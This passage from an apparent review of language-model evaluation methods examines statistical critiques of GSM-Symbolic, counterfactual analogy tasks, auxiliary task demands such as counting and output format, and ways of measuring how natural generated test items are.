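Ivanova and colleagues replied that variation of this kind is ordinary. Suppose a model has the same chance p of answering each question correctly. Its number of correct answers on N questions then follows a binomial distribution, with variance

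N × p × (1 − p)

For N = 100 and p = 0.791, Gemma2-9B's average, the standard deviation is about 4 points. The best and worst of 50 such scores typically lie about 4.5 standard deviations apart, or 18 points. The observed gap of 12 points is smaller than this simple model predicts. A smaller gap is expected because every set contains the same 100 templates, and some are reliably easy or hard for the model, which reduces the variation between sets.

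The same formula gives a more mundane reason for scores to vary more when questions get harder. The variance is largest at p = 0.5, so it grows as a good model's accuracy falls towards 50%. This doesn't fully explain the reported figures. Phi-3.5-mini's standard deviation with two added clauses was 6.3 points, but 100 independent questions can produce at most 5. Something else must have added to the spread, though it could simply have been smaller question sets.

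It is harder to tell whether the drop itself is real, because each model has only one score on the originals, from 100 questions. Phi-3.5-mini's score of 88% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 80% to 93%, which includes its variant score of 82.1%. Ivanova and colleagues applied Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often a gap at least this large would arise if the model were equally good at both kinds of question. Only 4 of the 25 models had a significant difference at the 5% level. Three (Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2) did worse on the variants, and Llama3-8b did better.

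Even two of those four are doubtful. In the study's full results, Gemma-7b has exactly the same variant score, 25.6%, as its instruction-tuned version, which has extra training in following instructions. Llama3-8b also has the same variant score as its instruction-tuned version, 74.6%. In both pairs, the scores on the originals are far apart. The identical scores look like copying errors, and that suspicion is supported by a later re-run, in which Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the originals and 47.7% on the variants, and Llama3-8b scored 55.0% and 47.4%.

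The other 21 models may still have been affected. With only 100 originals, a model scoring 88% would need to drop about 8 points for the test to detect it, and most of the drops were smaller. Fisher's test also ignores the fact that each variant shares a template with an original.

Ivanova and colleagues therefore also tested the models together, using the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which checks whether paired differences tend to go in one direction. Closely related models are not independent evidence, so they picked seven that were more distinct. The decline was significant at the 5% level but not at 1% when they used the largest model from each line, and the evidence was weaker when they used the smallest.

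The models tend to score higher on the originals than on the variants, but they all faced the same 100 originals. If those questions happened to have convenient numbers, every model would have benefited. The pattern suggests that the originals were easier for these models but doesn't establish why.

### The original authors' reply

Mirzadeh and colleagues answered this criticism in an appendix. They had used a one-sample t-test to compare the average score on the 50 sets with the score on the original questions, and found a significant difference for nearly all models. This test treats the score on the originals as exact. For Phi-3.5-mini, it compares an average of 82.1, uncertain by about half a point, with a score of 88 that it assumes has no uncertainty, so almost any gap would look significant.

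A fairer comparison treats the originals as one more set of the same kind. The score of 88 is then 1.7 standard deviations above the average. About one set in 25 would have a score that high by chance, so this is mild evidence of a drop. The researchers concede that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions.

They reject those assumptions. In their view, someone who understands a question will answer it correctly every time, whatever names it contains, so answers should not behave like tosses of a weighted coin. An ideal reasoner should get the same result on every renamed version as on the original question. Gemma2-9b did not, even though the numbers had not changed.

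The argument from inconsistent answers is better than the one from average scores, because larger numbers cannot explain a failure on a question with new names. But it sets a very high standard. Mirzadeh and colleagues admit that people make slips too and say that these would be extremely rare on such problems, though they offer no data from people. Inconsistent answers are good evidence that a model is unreliable, but both careless reasoning and pattern matching would produce them.

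### What a re-run found in 2026

In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the 21 open models. This gave them each model's answer to every question, so they could fit a separate mixed model for each language model, with a random effect per template. They repeated each fit on 2,000 resamplings of the templates to estimate its uncertainty.

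Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and for eight the drop was significant at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce about one such result in 20 tests. After a standard correction for multiple tests, only Phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, remained significant. That correction is designed to avoid even one false positive, so it is too strict for estimating how many models were affected. Eight probably overstates the number of reliable cases, but chance is unlikely to produce that many unless it came from the choice of original questions, which all the models shared.

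The researchers then compared the integers in all the original questions with those in the variants, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, D, which is the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. D was 0.12, so there is some value for which the share of integers at or below it is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals. The toy template is an extreme case of a general shift towards larger numbers.

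To measure the effect of the shift, they gave each question a number load:

γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

The sum includes every integer n written in digits in the question, so each extra digit adds about 1. The original toy question contains 31, 8, 9 and 62 and has a load of 5.1. One of its variants contains 71, 47, 30 and 238 and has a load of 7.4. Długosz and colleagues added γ to the mixed model to see how much of the variant effect remained among questions with equal loads.

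The results for the eight models appear below as odds ratios. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. A ratio of 0.5 means the odds on a variant are half those on its original.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | Odds ratio | Odds ratio, allowing for number load | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
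| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| Gemma-2b | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| Gemma-2-9b | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |
| Gemma-7b-it | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |

Długosz and colleagues correctly conclude that allowing for large numbers removes the statistical significance of the drop in half of these cases, but the size of the effect is more informative. Large numbers explain a good part of the drop for Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral. For Gemma-2b, the ratio only moved from 0.42 to 0.49, and the effect lost its significance mainly because it had been close to the threshold. Large numbers explain almost none of the drop for Gemma-2-9b, Mathstral and Llama-3-8B.

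The researchers also asked the eight models to write a short Python program for each question, in one of two formats, so that the computer did the arithmetic. Number load no longer had a significant effect on any model, and only one of the 16 comparisons between originals and variants was significant (Phi-3.5-mini in the simpler format, at p = 0.0495). Phi-2, which had lost 20 points on the variants, now did slightly better on them in one format and slightly worse in the other.

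The researchers also tried two formats that left the arithmetic to the model and only reworded the worked examples. Six of the eight drops lost significance in one format and seven in the other, so rewording the examples did nearly as much as removing the arithmetic. This weakens the evidence that arithmetic was to blame. The drops would probably have shrunk somewhat anyway, because the researchers had picked these eight models for their large drops, and large drops are partly due to chance. Only Phi-2 provides clear evidence that arithmetic was to blame, since its drop persisted in both reworded formats and disappeared with code.

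Such sensitivity to format is a problem for everyone in the dispute. On the same 100 originals, Gemma-2-2b scored 46% in the 2024 study and 24% in the re-run. Długosz and colleagues suspect that different model versions or small details of the prompt caused this 22-point difference, which is about three times the size of most of the variant effects being debated (around 7 points).

The re-run also covers only open models below 30 billion parameters, all from the original list and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. The load measure does not account for fractions, decimals or carrying. The findings help judge what the 2024 study established, but they cannot show how current models respond to changed numbers.

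### Whether a slip in arithmetic counts against reasoning

One of the re-run answers contains both an arithmetic error and a reasoning error. Given the variant with 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals, 30 rings and 238 toys in all, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148. It then subtracted 238 from 158, got −80, and declared the problem faulty. Subtracting the whole from its parts is a mistake about what the problem asks for, so better arithmetic would not have fixed it.

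Ivanova and colleagues make the same division. Solving a word problem means translating the text into operations and then carrying them out, and they regard only the translation as reasoning. Długosz and colleagues agree. Mirzadeh and colleagues agree in one respect, since they say they chose their number ranges to assess logical reasoning and not arithmetic. If arithmetic slips caused the drop, the test did not measure what its designers intended.

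There is a decent case for counting arithmetic errors as failures of reasoning. Adding 71, 47 and 30 on paper means applying a known procedure one step at a time, and these models had room to write out their working. Mirzadeh and colleagues connect their definition of logical reasoning to the ability to apply known steps to larger inputs. On that definition, a model that can add two-digit numbers but not three-digit ones lacks some of that ability. Choosing the steps and doing the calculation may also be hard to separate in practice. Długosz and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Shrestha, Kim and Ross, who found that larger numbers often worsen a model's choice of steps even when an external tool does the calculating.

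Whether an arithmetic slip counts against a model should depend on the claim being made. A slip counts like any other error if the claim is that the model can be trusted with schoolwork unaided. But if the claim is that models match patterns because they cannot work out what to calculate, slips are construct-irrelevant, and an evaluator should remove them with a calculator or a program before drawing conclusions.

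Arithmetic slips are unlikely to explain the whole drop. Mirzadeh and colleagues checked the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution has four equations, the chance that all are right falls from about 95.7% to 93.4%. That would account for 2.3 points of the drop, which was 7.9 points in the original study and 3.4 in the re-run.

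With two added clauses, 97.1% of the equations were still correct, but the model's score fell to 41.8%. At that rate, the model would get every equation right in 84% of its solutions even if each had six equations. Most of its failures on the longer problems must therefore have come from choosing the wrong steps, so Mirzadeh and colleagues have a stronger case here than with the changed numbers. Still, a conditional discount on a phone bill is a harder step than most in GSM8K, and failing at harder reasoning doesn't show that a model is incapable of reasoning.

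### The clause that should change nothing

The NoOp version produced by far the largest drops in accuracy, and the statistical objections don't apply to them. Ivanova and colleagues found that all 25 models did significantly worse on NoOp than on the original questions. The dispute over NoOp is about what its questions mean.

In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The question asks how many kiwis he has. The answer is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and gave 185. This trap seems fair, since the smaller kiwis still count toward the total.

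Other examples are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves of sourdough cost than 10 muffins if the buyers intend to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The answer key counts everything bought and gives $60. Both o1 models left out the donated items and gave $39. The key is defensible, but the word "if" ties the donation to the question, and a reader could reasonably assume that the donation matters. People don't usually attach irrelevant conditions to a question, and school problems seldom contain facts that the pupil should ignore.

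If that were the full explanation, models should stop making the mistake once the prompt shows that some clauses are irrelevant. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this by replacing the eight worked examples with eight NoOp questions whose solutions ignored the extra clause. Llama-3-8B did no better and Phi-3 did slightly worse. A person would probably have learned to ignore the clause, so the result counts against the charitable reading, although it comes from small models of 2024.

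*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to repeat the NoOp experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. According to the post, Apple never released the NoOp questions, so the testers used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a clause meant to be irrelevant to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. This produced 945 usable questions, on which accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. The testers then used another model, GPT-5.5, to check which clauses were truly irrelevant, and only 117 (12.4%) passed. On those questions, accuracy fell by between 0 and 2 points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

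GPT-4o is the most informative case because the testers used a version from August 2024. Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%. If its score hardly falls with clauses that have passed an audit, newer training cannot be the reason, and the clauses' content must matter a great deal.

The audit is open to question, though. Some of the clauses it rejected do alter the problem, such as one stating that three of a player's baskets counted for two points instead of three. Others seem irrelevant, such as the remark that the same bags held 8 kilograms each last season. A careful reader would ignore that remark, so the audit probably removed fair traps along with unfair ones. The audit may also be circular, because a clause that one language model easily recognises as irrelevant is probably one that other models easily ignore.

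The judgements were also not very stable. A second audit, by Claude Opus, kept 36% of the clauses, and the two auditors agreed only modestly more than chance (0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). The drop was indistinguishable from zero under both audits, but a score based on 117 questions can easily be off by 4 points, so the audits could have missed a small real effect.

The re-run makes it likely that ambiguous clauses caused a large part of the original NoOp drop, but the kiwi answers show that they did not cause all of it. To measure how much each cause contributed, someone would need to show the original clauses to people who have not seen the answer key and count how many also leave out the donated bread.

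## Extra demands that altered tasks place on the solver

Larger numbers made some GSM-Symbolic questions harder, although its designers wanted to measure reasoning, not arithmetic. The harder arithmetic is an auxiliary demand, something an item requires of the solver that is not part of the construct. Other auxiliary demands can include counting positions in a list, keeping an unfamiliar convention in mind, or writing the answer in a rigid format.

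Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, take the idea of auxiliary demands from developmental psychology. A young child may fail a test because the question confuses her or because she has to remember too much at once, and the tester may wrongly conclude that she lacks the ability being tested. In an arithmetic test, using larger numbers would be a legitimate way to raise the difficulty, while putting the sums in a story would add an auxiliary demand.

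Evaluators who want to rule out memorisation often change one of the task's rules as well as its names and numbers. A model that has memorised the ordinary version then has little to recall, but the altered task may also require things that the ordinary one did not. If the model's accuracy falls, the reason could be that it can no longer rely on memory or that the task demands more.

### Analogies in a reordered alphabet

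The longest argument over this problem concerns letter-string analogies, which the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed as a simplified way to study how people make analogies. For example, if a b c d changes to a b c e, most people say that i j k l changes to i j k m. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, scored above the average of 57 university students on most types of these problems.

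GPT-3 might have seen similar puzzles in its training data, so Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet and printed the new order in the prompt. The shuffled alphabet begins with x y l k w b f z t n and ends with p d i c s e.

Suppose a problem uses a reordered alphabet in which b, f, z, t and n are consecutive, as are p, d, i, c and s. If b f z t changes to b f z n, the rule is to replace the last letter with the next one in that alphabet, so p d i c changes to p d i s. A solver who used the ordinary alphabet would see t move back six places to n and would miss the rule.

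GPT-3 did poorly on such problems. *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning* (Lewis and Mitchell, 2024) then varied the alphabet more systematically, reordering 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters and adding two invented alphabets of symbols such as punctuation marks. Lewis and Mitchell gave the problems to 134 people and three OpenAI models. People were about equally accurate on every alphabet, while the models were less accurate when letters were reordered and less accurate still with symbols. Across all alphabets, people got 75.3% right, GPT-3 48.8%, GPT-3.5 35.0% and GPT-4 45.2%. Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models' earlier success may have depended on similar sequences in their training data.

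In *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2024) also found that children and adults easily carried their analogy-solving skill over to Greek letters and symbols, but the language models tested did not.

The steady human scores show that the new alphabets add little difficulty for people, who can glance back at the printed order, but the alphabets could still make the task harder for a language model.

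### Checking that the model understood the change

A model might fail an altered task simply because it ignored the new convention. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) altered a convention in each of 11 tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9, where 27 + 15 makes 43 instead of 42. To check that the model was using the new convention, they added a counterfactual comprehension check, a question that must be much simpler than the main task and have a different answer under each convention. For the sums, they asked which number comes next after a given one. Base 9 has no digit 9, so 30 comes after 28, and a model that answers 29 is still using base 10.

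Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 and the three other models they tested scored above chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently worse than on the ordinary ones. They concluded that the models had some general skill but also relied on procedures that work only under the usual conventions.

Lewis and Mitchell used the same kind of control, asking the models which letter comes after or before a given one in the reordered alphabet. When the reordering had affected the letters being asked about, GPT-4 almost always named the next letter correctly and named the previous one correctly 97% of the time. GPT-3.5 named the previous letter correctly only 49% of the time when two letters had been moved. GPT-3.5's failures on problems that involve stepping backwards through the alphabet are therefore poor evidence about its grasp of analogy.

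A model that passes the check can apply the new convention once, when asked directly, but may still lose track of it while doing something else. Small error rates also compound over several steps. A model that applies a convention correctly 97% of the time will get ten applications in a row right only 74% of the time, if its errors are independent. GPT-4's 45.2% is well below that, so isolated slips in looking up letters probably don't explain its failures.

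The check also doesn't measure whether the altered task is harder in itself. Someone who knows what follows 28 in base 9 will still add more slowly in base 9 than in base 10. Wu and colleagues acknowledge this, and attribute a drop in performance to overfitting to the ordinary version only if the two versions are about equally hard. They also call their checks heuristic, because they relied on intuition to decide what counts as a simpler question.

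### Whether the letter problems require counting

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024), in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, argue that language models' low scores on problems with a new alphabet could reflect poor counting instead of poor analogical reasoning. In their view, a solver has to convert each letter into its position in the new alphabet, which requires precise counting, and language models are known to count badly.

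To test this, they used a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. It typically wrote a short program to look up the positions, without anyone suggesting it. In the example above, the relevant positions are:

| Letter | b | f | z | t | n | p | d | i | c | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 |

Written as numbers, the analogy becomes 6 7 8 9 → 6 7 8 10, and the answer to 21 22 23 24 is 21 22 23 25, or p d i s in letters. GPT-4 solved 70 of 120 problems with code, about as well as people did, but it did far worse without code. Hodel and West had published their problems before GPT-4's training data ended, but a newly shuffled alphabet gave nearly identical results, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain them.

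The original comparison was not quite fair, since the model with code could reason at length while the model without it could give only an answer. The journal version, by Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025), corrected this. GPT-4 alone got 21.7% right, and the version with code got 22.5% when told not to use it. Step-by-step reasoning without code raised GPT-4's accuracy, but not to the level of people or of the model with code, so running code made the difference.

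It is less clear that the problems require counting. In a longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Lewis and Mitchell reply that nobody needs to know that c is the 24th letter to see that s comes after it. This is a good reply for their own simple problems, which only involve neighbouring letters, but it is weaker for half of Webb and colleagues' problems, in which the solver has to skip a letter. For example, q a h v changes to q a h m, where m is two places after v. This requires a kind of counting, though only up to two, and people also found these problems harder.

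Webb and colleagues also report that GPT-4 could name the distance between two letters only 10.8% of the time, even though the letters were at most two places apart. This is consistent with its near-perfect score on the comprehension check, because the check gives a letter and asks for its neighbour, which is what a solver does when applying a rule. Naming the distance between t and n is closer to discovering the rule. Webb and colleagues treat that step as counting and therefore as an auxiliary demand. Lewis and Mitchell say that understanding what "successor" means in a new alphabet is exactly what their problems were meant to test. The two sides therefore disagree partly about the construct, and accuracy figures alone cannot settle that disagreement.

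Besides counting, the code turned the string of letters into an ordinary series of numbers, which removed much of the unfamiliarity that the shuffled alphabet had introduced. Webb and colleagues answer that people also solve problems by recasting them in a familiar form, and that GPT-4 chose to do this unprompted. *Modelling Analogies and Analogical Reasoning* (2025), a survey, lists such recasting among the processes that Lewis and Mitchell's results call into question. If recasting is part of analogical reasoning, the model deserves credit for doing it with code, but without code it failed at part of the construct, not just at an auxiliary demand.

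The experiment therefore better supports a claim about GPT-4 with code than one about GPT-4 alone. A more precise test would give GPT-4 a tool that returns a letter's neighbours but no numbers. If accuracy recovered, the difficulty would lie in finding letters. Otherwise, it would lie in working out the rule.

The results by type of problem show where code helped:

| What changes in the string | Correct with code, out of 20 | Errors that fit another valid rule |
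|---|---|---|
| Last letter moves forward | 19 | 0 |
| Repeated letter disappears | 18 | 1 |
| First letter moves back | 16 | 0 |
| Sequence gains a letter | 11 | 0 |
| Two letters swap into order | 6 | 6 |
| Wrong letter gets corrected | 0 | 16 |

All nine errors on extending a sequence came from problems that skip a letter. The model had assumed a gap of one without running code to check, which fits the counting explanation. Of the 34 errors in the last two rows, 22 had a different cause. The model followed a rule that fitted the example but was not the one the researchers intended, and better counting cannot help a solver tell which rule that is. If b f g h i changes to e f g h i, for example, the rule could be to restore alphabetical order or to make the first letter e.

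### A second puzzle without an alphabet

Lewis and Mitchell also altered a puzzle in which counting through an alphabet plays no part. In a digit matrix, the solver fills a blank in a three-by-three grid of numbers. If the rows are 2 2 2, 5 5 5 and 6 6 blank, the missing number is 6. The blank is normally in the bottom right corner. Lewis and Mitchell moved it to a random place in one variant and replaced the digits with symbols in another. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

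| | Original | Blank moved | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 71.5 | 77.1 | 70.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 81.3 | 48.0 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4 | 81.0 | 47.7 | 79.2 |

Unfamiliar symbols made almost no difference to the models' performance on the matrix problems, though they had hurt it badly on the letter problems. The symbol matrices left out every problem that depended on numerical order, so the models may struggle more with unfamiliar orders than with unfamiliar characters.

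Moving the blank lowered both models' scores by more than 30 points. Poor counting does not obviously explain the drop, but another auxiliary demand might. These models produce text by continuing it, so when the blank comes last, the answer is the next thing to write. When the blank is in the middle, the model has to supply something that belongs earlier in the text. GPT-4 correctly identified the blank's position in all nine checks, but that shows only that it could find the blank.

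Defenders of the models can attribute almost any failure to an auxiliary demand, but this explanation has little support until someone removes that demand, leaves the rest of the task unchanged and finds that accuracy recovers. Webb and colleagues partly did this for letter strings, but nobody in the exchange did it for the moved blank.

### Later work on other models

De Varda, Saponaro and Marelli (2025), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, repeated the original 2023 study with Mixtral-8x7B, a model anyone can download, and confirmed the effects on digit matrices. They used the original materials, so their results support the claim that models can solve the ordinary problems but don't show whether they can solve altered ones.

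*Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) tests altered alphabets on Llama 3.1 70B. The model's accuracy fell from 35% with the ordinary alphabet to zero with the most heavily reordered ones, though it could name the next or previous item in familiar lists 98% of the time. Each alphabet had only 20 prompts, so 35% means seven correct answers. The direction of the change agrees with Lewis and Mitchell, but the low accuracy on the ordinary alphabet suggests the new order was not the model's only difficulty.

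*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) scores small models letter by letter on problems that use the ordinary alphabet. In one problem type, the first letter moves back by one, so b c d becomes a c d. After two worked examples, a Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time but copied the last letter correctly every time. Scoring only whole answers would hide this difference. Determining whether the model detected that the first letter had to change would require looking at the wrong letters it produced.

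None of this work tests a leading model of 2026. Lewis and Mitchell deliberately left out models trained to reason step by step, and the published version of their longer paper, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in GPT Models*, limits its claim to GPT models. The exchange is a good guide to interpreting a drop in performance on an altered task, but it does not establish whether current systems would show one.

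### Why smaller models lose more

Hu and Frank tested whether auxiliary demands affect all models equally by measuring the same abilities in more and less demanding ways. One comparison was between producing an answer and choosing from a fixed set. In a typical question, someone pays $13 in total for a coat and a chair, the chair is $10 dearer, and the model must find the price of the coat. The tempting answer is $3 and the correct one is $1.50. In the more demanding version, the model had to write the answer. In the less demanding one, Hu and Frank checked whether the model gave a higher probability to $1.50 than to $3. They made the same comparison with digit matrices.

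In the other comparison, which concerned knowledge of language, the researchers either asked the model which of two sentences was more grammatical or checked which one it assigned a higher probability. Answering the question also requires understanding the instruction and replying with a 1 or a 2, neither of which is part of knowing grammar. The researchers made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage.

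In all four areas, the more demanding method gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training. If small models lacked the abilities being tested, they should have done badly with either method. A demanding test can therefore exaggerate the difference between small and large models. This may partly explain why changing the numbers in GSM-Symbolic lowered small models' scores the most.

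Choosing between two answers is not always a better measure of the ability, though. A model could favor the correct answer over one particular alternative without being able to solve the problem. Hu and Frank also cite a study by West and colleagues in which models did better at producing answers than at choosing them, and suggest that the wrong options may have been unusually tempting. Changing the format can therefore introduce a new auxiliary demand while removing the old one.

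### An output format that required counting words

Format caused a more severe problem in Kim and Linzen's *COGS* (2020), a generated test of whether models can work out the meaning of new sentences. The model has to translate each sentence into a logical form, which is a formula that states its meaning. For "John ate the cookie", the required formula is:

> *cookie(x₃); eat.agent(x₁, John) AND eat.theme(x₁, x₃)

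The formula for "John ate the cookie" describes an eating event, x₁, in which John does the eating and the cookie, x₃, gets eaten. The subscripts are word positions counted from zero, so "ate" is word 1 and "cookie" is word 3. Adding "Yesterday" at the front would change x₁ to x₂ and x₃ to x₄, although the eating and the cookie are the same. The solver must also put the parts of the formula in the order of these numbers.

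The rules for numbering variables and ordering the parts around "AND" don't affect meaning. Using x₇ for the event and x₂ for the cookie throughout, or swapping the two parts, would give a logically equivalent formula, but a scorer that requires an exact match would reject it. A model could therefore interpret a sentence correctly and still fail because it miscounted the words.

Models of the time seemed unable to solve some parts of the COGS test, which looked like evidence that they could not combine familiar words and structures in new ways. Wu, Manning and Potts (2023), in *ReCOGS*, traced these failures to incidental features of the formulas the models had to produce. When they rewrote the formulas in equivalent forms that removed demands unrelated to meaning, even basic models began to succeed on these parts. The revised test was still very hard, so the original format explained only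 part of the difficulty.

Other researchers had tried to fix the problem by removing the variables. Wu, Manning and Potts found that this also made the task easier for models, but that the simplified formulas could not express some of the meanings in COGS. The change therefore removed part of the construct along with the auxiliary demand.

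## Natural and unnatural wording

A generated question can test the intended skill and still sound unlike anything a person would write. Evaluators tend to call all such questions unnatural, but the word covers several defects that don't all affect scores in the same way.

### What can be unnatural about a question

Some instances are ungrammatical. The pencil template allows a gift of one pencil, so it can produce "Maya gives 1 pencils to a friend." This happens in 32 of the 879 combinations of numbers, or about 4%.

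Other text is grammatical, but nobody would write it. Every pencil instance uses the buyer's name three times, because the program has no data on which pronoun goes with the name. A person would more likely write "Maya buys 4 boxes of 12 pencils and gives 9 to a friend. How many does she have left?"

An item's content can be implausible even when its wording is ordinary. For example, if the template allowed more boxes, an item might have Maya buy 400 boxes of 10 pencils and take 4,000 pencils home.

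A question can also use plain words and sensible numbers but ask for something nobody would need to know. Suppose the template asked for the number of boxes multiplied by the number of pencils given away. For Maya, the answer would be 4 × 9 = 36.

A few lines of code can fix agreement errors such as "1 pencils", and a narrower range of values can keep the quantities sensible, but a pointless question needs a new template.

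### Ratings by people

The obvious way to measure naturalness is to ask people. *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts* (Olsen and Padó, 2026) had 16 crowd workers rate 200 strange sentences from 1 (nonsensical) to 7 (makes sense). Agreement between raters was poor, with a Kendall's tau of 0.164, where 0 means no association and 1 means the same ordering.

The workers then rated the sentences again after reading a short context that a language model had written to make sense of them. The average rating rose from about 3.9 to about 5.4. The rating for "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6. One context that helped described lightning that made the objects in a portrait seem to run.

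The raters were therefore judging the situations they could imagine as well as the sentences. Buying 60 watermelons is odd in a shop but normal in a maths textbook. Evaluators should tell raters where the text is supposed to appear and average the ratings over many raters. Agreement in this study may be unusually low because Olsen and Padó picked sentences from collections of deliberately strange ones.

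### Probability under a language model

A cheaper measure is the probability that a language model gives to the text. The trouble is that this number mixes several kinds of unnaturalness. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, derive two approximations that explain why:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + c

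Here m is the message that the sentence expresses, ε is the small probability of making a grammatical error, and c is roughly constant. An unlikely message lowers the probability just as an error does. Suppose that an error always makes a sentence 1,000 times less probable:

| | Grammatical version | Ungrammatical version |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible message | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹³ |
| Implausible message | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹⁸ |

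A language model can give a grammatical sentence with an implausible message a lower probability than an ungrammatical sentence with a plausible one. Hu and colleagues found that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, gave "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". People usually write about only one moon, so the plural is less plausible.

They also pooled sentences from five English datasets and tried to use probability to separate the grammatical ones from the ungrammatical ones. Given a random sentence of each kind, a perfect measure would always score the grammatical one higher, and a useless measure would do so half the time. None of the measures they tried, including some that adjust for sentence length and word frequency, did so more than 75% of the time. An evaluator can therefore use a low probability to flag a generated question for inspection, but not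 to determine whether anything is wrong with the question or what the problem is.

### Asking a language model to judge

An evaluator could instead ask a language model which wording is acceptable, but this risks building the models' own weaknesses into the test. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, studied grammar tests in which a model must prefer the acceptable sentence of a pair. They asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to rate each sentence separately, and flagged a pair if the sentence meant to be acceptable did not get the higher rating.

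People judged many of the flagged pairs to be fine. Among pairs where most human judges supported the intended answer, ten open models scored 18.9 points lower on the flagged pairs than on the others. Deleting the flagged pairs raised the models' average accuracy by 5.6 points, while deleting the same number at random made no difference. The ranking of the models hardly changed.

The sentences in one Quebec French pair differ only in that one uses the French word *copinages* and the other uses the English loanword *plugs*. Although 92% of the native speakers chose the French word, only 20% of the models got the pair right, and six of the seven automatic checks that Tang and Qu tried flagged it. Deleting the pair would have removed a sentence that sounds natural to native speakers, along with evidence of a real failure of the models.

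### Telling generated text from natural text

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell generated questions from natural ones and test it on new questions. If it does no better than chance, it has found no difference between them. The better the classifier, the more convincing this result is, because a weak classifier will miss differences that a reader would notice.

High accuracy is even harder to interpret, because a classifier could separate pencil instances from ordinary homework just from the word "pencils", which is not a defect. The classifier is more useful if the evaluator first matches the two sets for topic and length, then examines which features it relies on.

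### Realism ratings

People can also compare a natural and a generated instance side by side and say which seems more realistic. More simply, they can rate a mixture of the two without knowing where each instance came from. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used such blind ratings in *IdeaAMBIG*, which tests whether models notice when the description of a research method lacks a detail needed to implement it. They took real gaps from reproducibility reports and GitHub discussions, and constructed others by altering exactly one essential detail in a complete description.

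Two machine-learning researchers rated 50 real and 50 constructed instances without knowing which were which. They judged 93% of the real instances and 91% of the constructed ones realistic. With about 100 judgements of each kind, the data are also compatible with a true gap of 9 points. The constructed instances came from controlled edits, so most of each description was still about a real project. The result is therefore only weak evidence about slot-filling, where the program supplies the whole text.

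Realistic constructed instances may be easier than real ones. Ma and colleagues asked 13 models whether a description was complete, and 12 did better on the constructed set than on the real one. On a measure that gives both possible answers equal weight, GPT-5.6-Sol scored 86.4 on the constructed set and 67.5 on the real set. Ma and colleagues say that the gaps in the constructed descriptions were generally more explicit. Those gaps were also mostly missing steps, while the real ones were mostly ambiguities.

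### BLiMP and its glaciers

Researchers can't tell from any of these measures whether unnatural wording distorts a score. They need to compare scores on natural and unnatural items. Much of the relevant work concerns grammar.

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known test, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, all generated from templates that linguists wrote. Only one sentence in each pair is acceptable, as in "The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim". A model gets the pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The program that fills the templates chooses from more than 3,000 words and follows rules about which words fit together, but it still produces unnatural sentences like "Sam ran around some glaciers".

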